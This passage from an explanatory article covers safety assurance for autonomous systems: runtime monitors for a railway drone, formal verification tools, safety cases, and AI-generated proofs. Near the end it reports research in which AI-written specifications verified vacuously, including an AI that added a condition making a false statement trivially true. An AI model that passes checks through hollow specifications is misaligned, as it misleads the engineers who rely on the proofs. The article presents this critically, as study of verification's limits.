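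The results show that the design can work on real hardware, but they come from individual runs and don't provide a failure rate. Three of the seven authors also hold shares in the company behind the software that isolates the monitor from the network. More importantly for the risk model, the network and the monitor both depended on one laser scanner. The team didn't study sensor faults, but they recommend adding a module to detect them.

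### What if there is no safe action?

A rover can stop, but a drone over a crowd with a failing battery may have no good option. Adelard, a safety consultancy within NCC Group, addresses this problem in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, commissioned the report, which is advice rather than official guidance. Adelard states that every monitor needs a recovery strategy. Because developers tend to use AI for tasks that conventional software can't do, Adelard expects that there will usually be no conventional system to take over, so a human will have to.

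Tudor's drone can't rely on a human, because the radio link may be down. Its backup only has to end the flight without hurting anyone, which is much easier than finishing the inspection, and conventional software can often do it.

Even that requires somewhere to land, so the designer has to make sure in advance that the drone never flies out of reach of a landing site. If it keeps three minutes of battery in reserve and flies at 15 metres per second, it can reach a site 2.7 kilometres away, or 1.8 kilometres away against a headwind of 5 metres per second. The monitor could then turn the drone back before the last suitable site goes out of range. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception to be safe. Both approaches limit where the vehicle can go.

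### What if the monitor is too cautious?

A monitor's limits can be too strict. Adelard describes a trade-off in which tighter limits make an AI easier to monitor but take away some of the reasons for using it. Nesti and colleagues faced this trade-off with their rover. In a corridor only about two metres wide, large safety zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops, so they made the zones smaller.

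Needless interventions also carry risks. Suppose the monitor intervenes wrongly once every ten hours, while the AI issues an unsafe command once every 100 hours. Ten out of every eleven interventions would then be unnecessary. If each one meant an emergency landing, and one landing in a million hurt somebody, the needless landings alone would cause injuries at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is all the target allows. A designer can reduce this risk by having the monitor try gentler responses first, such as slowing down or steering back to the track, and land only if those fail.

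### Carrying on after an intervention

If the drone lands every time it meets a difficulty, the inspection never gets done. O'Halloran and colleagues address this in "Robust AI Planning" by focusing on persistence, which they define as the ability to continue to achieve a task safely.

This kind of planner searches rather than learns, and someone has to describe the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires and changes. For the railway drone, "fly to the next signal" might require 10% charge and use 3%. The number of sequences the planner might have to search grows very quickly with their length. With ten actions to choose from at each step, there are 10¹² sequences of twelve steps. Planners therefore use heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first.

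O'Halloran and colleagues explain why this works poorly on a drone's on-board computer. Planners typically need memory and processing power that can grow as needed, so developers often run them in the cloud before the mission. Because of the heuristics, a planner might not return an answer at all. A drone has a fixed amount of memory, may have lost its link to the cloud, and needs a new plan before its battery runs out.

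The proposed solution is to generate a separate hardware planner for each domain. A general-purpose planner has to accept any task someone can describe, but a planner for a railway inspection drone only has to handle that drone's actions. Its designers could therefore, in principle, fix the amount of memory in advance and limit the search time. However, a very different task would probably need a new design.

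Replanning can also be fast without special hardware. *On-line planning and scheduling* describes a general-purpose planner that controlled prototype printers while they were running and was hundreds of times faster than the best off-line planners. In other fields, replanning can still take enough computation to hinder practical use, according to *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, which proposes assessing how well a plan copes with changed conditions so that fewer new plans are needed.

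A plan has an advantage over a neural network's next steering command because it sets out the whole sequence of actions before the drone carries out any of them. Adelard suggests testing such sequences on a digital twin, a computer model of the real system, before using them. The monitor would still have to check each command in flight, because a plan can be valid for the task as described and still lead the drone into a crane missing from the description.

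## What does formal verification prove, and what does it leave open?

After the designers of the railway drone decide what its monitor should do in every combination of faults, they still have to show that the monitor's software does it. D-RisQ compares each stage of development with the previous one, largely by automatic proof, down to the code that runs on the processor. This can rule out many kinds of mistake, but the proofs start from the written requirements, which people have to get right by other means.

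### From structured English to machine code

The process begins with system requirements in structured English, which restricts phrasing so that each sentence has one clear meaning. Engineers turn these into software requirements precise enough for a tool to analyse. They then draw a design in Simulink and Stateflow, two common graphical tools for modelling control systems, and produce source code from it. A compiler translates the source code into executable code.

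| Stage | What engineers compare | D-RisQ's tool | What a proof can count towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | The requirements with one another | Kapture | Showing that they are consistent and verifiable |
| Design | The design with the software requirements | Modelworks | Showing that the design complies |
| Source code | The code with the design | CLawZ | Showing that the code complies |
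| Executable code | The processor's instructions with the stages above | FEVER, a proof of concept | Replacing some tests |

DO-178C sets objectives for each stage, which developers usually meet through reviews and tests. DO-333 allows them to use a proof instead if the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer also has to justify the assumptions behind the proof. The tool must be checked too, because a bug in it could hide a bug in the drone. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to show that a tool is trustworthy enough for its task.

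A tool can compare two stages only if both are in the same mathematical form. To put them in that form, D-RisQ relies partly on a language from the project behind seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, according to Tudor's abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026).

The step in the last row of the table is the least mature. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) describes how D-RisQ and a partner developed FEVER on a simple decision-making program in C. They used a mathematical description of an ARM 7 processor's instructions and hoped to "drastically" cut the testing that drones need. Nine years later, the summit abstract still refers to the "potential" for verifying executable code. Until that step is routine, a proof about the source code doesn't show whether the compiler translated it correctly, so developers have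 to check the translation with tests.

### Two rules that conflict

Take two plausible requirements for the drone: "when the battery falls to the reserve level, return home at the next control step" and "when navigation is lost, do not attempt to return". Let *b*ₜ be the battery reading at step *t*, as a whole percentage, and let the reserve be 20. Let *L*ₜ mean that navigation is lost at step *t*, and let *c*ₜ be the command that the monitor sends. Then the rules are:

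1. If *b*ₜ ≤ 20, then *c*ₜ₊₁ = return.
2. If *L*ₜ, then *c*ₜ ≠ return.

Writing the rules this way requires deciding what "falls to the reserve level" means. If it meant *b*ₜ = 20, a drone whose reading jumped from 21 to 19 would never return home.

A checker searches for a conflict, which is a situation in which no command satisfies both rules. It soon finds one in which the battery reads 20 at step 7 and navigation is lost at step 8. Rule 1 requires a return at step 8 and rule 2 forbids it, so no program can obey both.

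An engineer might add "unless navigation is lost" to rule 1 and check navigation at the same moment as the battery: if *b*ₜ ≤ 20 and not *L*ₜ, then return. The checker then finds another conflict, where the battery reads 20 at step 7 while navigation still works, but navigation fails at step 8. The exception has to refer instead to *L*ₜ₊₁, the state of navigation when the monitor sends the command.

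The rules are now consistent, but they have a gap. With a low battery and no navigation, the drone must not return, but it may do anything else, including continue the inspection. A checker can find this gap too if the engineer uses it to test whether the rules determine a single command whenever the battery is low. The engineer could close the gap with a third rule: if *b*ₜ ≤ 20 and *L*ₜ₊₁, then *c*ₜ₊₁ = land.

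The same reasoning can then check a design against the rules. Suppose a programmer types "less than 20" instead of "20 or less". A tester who tried readings of 19 and 21 would see nothing wrong, but the checker would report 20 as a counterexample.

### What the checker can't find

Suppose the drone has a low battery and loses navigation above the track as a train approaches. Rule 3 requires it to land. A proof that the software obeys the rules would still be valid, because no rule covers trains. Somebody has to think of the hazard before a rule can cover it. If an engineer then adds "never land on the track", the checker can show that the new rule conflicts with rule 3, and the team can look for a better response.

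A wrong battery reading causes a different problem. If the true charge is 12% but the gauge reads 30%, rule 1 doesn't apply and the drone can fly on. The engineer can allow for some error by assuming the gauge is never off by more than 5 points and raising the threshold to 25%. The monitor will then send the drone home, or land it, whenever the true charge is 20% or less. But this guarantee depends on the 5-point assumption, which only measurements of real gauges can support.

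The checker also can't determine whether 20% is enough to get home, which depends partly on the battery's age. A battery that has lost a quarter of its capacity holds only three quarters as much energy at 20% as it did when new, so a reserve that was adequate at first may be too small two years later, even though the software and its proof haven't changed.

### The steam boiler

D-RisQ's most detailed public demonstration is a program that has to keep a steam boiler's water level within safe limits even when pumps or sensors fail. The computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial published this problem in 1996 as a challenge for formal methods. In *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*, O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025) describe how a team of professional software engineers tackled it with commercially supported tools. The team wrote system requirements in structured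 English from Abrial's informal description, then developed code from them, using automatic verification along the way. The paper also covers the hours spent on development and verification, the credit a developer might claim under DO-333, and the limits of those claims.

The boiler example comes from the nuclear sector, but the team used the aerospace standard because more people understand it. In *Accessible Formal Methods*, a message that pointed the safety engineers' mailing list to a report on the boiler, Tudor (2024) mentioned "some possible certification claims". Tudor was right to call them "possible", because the boiler is an exercise and a regulator might not accept the same claims for a real plant.

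The study is good evidence that ordinary engineers can take a moderately complex controller through the process, but weaker evidence about cost. To test the 80% saving that D-RisQ advertises, someone would need to know how long a similar team would take to build the same controller in the usual way. That saving would also be hard to achieve. If checking takes 60% of a conventional budget, even free checking would save only 60%, so the tools would also have to halve the cost of everything else, perhaps by catching mistakes before they lead to expensive rework.

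### Robots and boats

In *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019) report on two publicly funded projects, one on large swarms of simple robots and one on small swarms of autonomous sea vessels. They first verified the design of each vehicle against its specification. They then combined the specifications and checked whether the whole swarm would behave as required.

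The second check is much easier when it can ignore the details of each design. Twenty vessels with 100 possible states each have 10⁴⁰ joint states. If each vessel's specification reduces those 100 states to four modes, such as "holding course" and "giving way", only about 10¹² combinations remain. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The swarm needs its own check, because vehicles that each follow their rules can still block one another. At sea, when two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way. If three vessels approach the same point from directions 120 degrees apart, each has another to starboard. If each one stops to give way, all three obey their specifications but remain stopped.

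The projects dealt with designs modelled in Simulink and Stateflow, so their results apply to those models. Waves, engines and radio links affect whether real boats behave like the models, and these need separate evidence.

### The railway drones

Digital Tethering is the project closest to Tudor's argument. It keeps a drone inside a safety corridor along a railway using on-board navigation and ground beacons. The company Drone Major leads the project for Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railways, and D-RisQ wrote the safety software.

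In 2025 the Civil Aviation Authority authorized Drone Major to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the remote pilot can't see them, over critical infrastructure and in airspace open to other aircraft. Computer Weekly's *Long-range drones to fly across UK’s critical national infrastructure* reports that this made trials possible on a 12-kilometre route near Wolverhampton. The authority's Sophie O'Sullivan said such projects provide "essential data to shape future policies and regulations". That is a reason to permit trials, but it doesn't show that the software is safe enough for routine use. The article doesn't mention D-RisQ or formal verification.

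Dominic Mottram, Network Rail's programme manager, told Global Railway Review that the projects' potential "could even be a game-changer" for reliability and safety. The magazine reports that the drones should reduce the £55 million a year that trespass and vandalism cost in delays. Any saving would come from finding trespassers sooner, so it would not show whether formal verification makes software cheaper.

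The claims about verification come from D-RisQ. In its statement for Midlands Aerospace, the company says that its software "underpins flight safety" and that it delivered the software faster and more cheaply than traditional methods would have. It adds that the project followed DO-178C and used DO-333, "which we understand is a world first". Tudor's article uses the more careful phrase "processes designed to meet DO-333". D-RisQ says it followed the guidance, but doesn't claim that an authority confirmed compliance. The approval shows that the regulator accepted trials of a system that includes D-RisQ's software, but not how much the proofs contributed to that decision.

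### Where accidents come from

People who build safety cases have a more basic reservation about proof. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, of which verification is the seventh and the safety case is the last. Earlier steps include describing the environment, analysing hazards, writing safety requirements, and checking that those requirements cover all the hazards.

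According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, even though the industry uses "very little formal verification". They trace all modern aircraft failures to the requirements. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Their paper isn't a reply to Tudor, but it casts doubt on the hope that proof will make aircraft much safer, because D-RisQ's tools mostly improve verification, which already works.

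This is less of a problem for Tudor's claim about cost. Airliner manufacturers achieved this record with reviews and tests that Bloomfield and Rushby call "slow and expensive", and a small drone company may be unable to afford them. If proof can give the same assurance for less money, it's worth having. Formal methods also help somewhat with requirements, as the battery example shows. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some checks on requirements can be automated, but they think the work as a whole needs human skill and experience.

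A safety case gives proof a definite but limited place. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, lists five building blocks for the argument, and "calculation or proof" is one of them. For the railway drone, an engineer could use them like this:

- **Decomposition:** split "the flights are acceptably safe" into one claim for each hazard.
- **Concretion:** define "acceptably safe" as a limit, such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.
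- **Substitution:** argue that what is true of the design model is also true of the installed software.
- **Calculation or proof:** prove that the software sends the right command in every case that the specification covers.
- **Evidence incorporation:** use laboratory results to support the claim about the battery gauge.

Stroud also describes British nuclear practice, which would apply to a real version of the steam boiler. The justification has two "legs": evidence that the manufacturer followed good practice, and independent checks on the finished product, which may include statistical testing. The same technique can't count toward both legs. A manufacturer that relied on D-RisQ's proofs would therefore still need other evidence, possibly of the statistical kind that Daniels and Tudor distrust.

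The University of York has published two guides to safety cases for autonomous systems. AMLAS covers a machine-learning component, from its safety requirements and training data to its deployment. Under AMLAS, both testing and formal verification can serve as evidence about the trained model. SACE covers the whole vehicle in its surroundings. It includes assurance techniques and an example safety argument, according to the University of York's *The Safety-Critical Systems Club seminar*. A developer using both guides for the railway drone would have to justify the choice of training pictures and the limits on where the drone may fly, as well as any proof about its monitor.

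Tudor would probably accept most of this. The article on drones says of the railway project that "we have to build a safety argument that allows safe operation". So the disagreement is largely about how much that argument should rely on proof.

### Cheaper proofs and the requirements they need

The traditional objection to formal verification is its cost. The seL4 kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C, but its proof took years of expert work. AI is changing this quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

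EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 points at which test programs call the libraries. They show that, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs' length at about 180 million lines. One program of 18,000 instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. No person could review that much, but a small, trusted program can check it. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

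This supports Tudor's view that verified software doesn't have to be expensive. Claude's proofs are about compiled code, for which D-RisQ has so far shown only a proof of concept.

Anthropic could get its specifications with little effort, though, because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's system converted these tests into specifications automatically. Almost every program should avoid crashing, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. Avoiding crashes isn't enough to satisfy the drone's rules, because a monitor could run for years without crashing and still send the drone home with no navigation.

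AI can also write specifications, but a successful proof doesn't show that the specifications are good. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which an AI writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On 164 small programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% included no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% tied the proof to a definition in the specification.

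Those figures partly reflect the set-up, because the example in the AI's instructions had no such statement either. But when Vempaty and colleagues built a system that always made the connection, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two other sets of tasks. In their example, a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes verification.

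Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this, but the examples are persuasive. In one, an AI had to translate the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). It added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became true only because no case could contradict it.

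The drone's specification could go wrong in the same way. If it included an assumption that the battery reading never falls below 25, every program would satisfy "return home at 20", including one that ignores the battery. An engineer can catch this by having the checker search for a flight in which the reading reaches 20. It will report that none exists, which shows that the assumption is wrong. The problem with the approaching train is harder to catch, because an engineer has to think of trains before using the checker to look for one.
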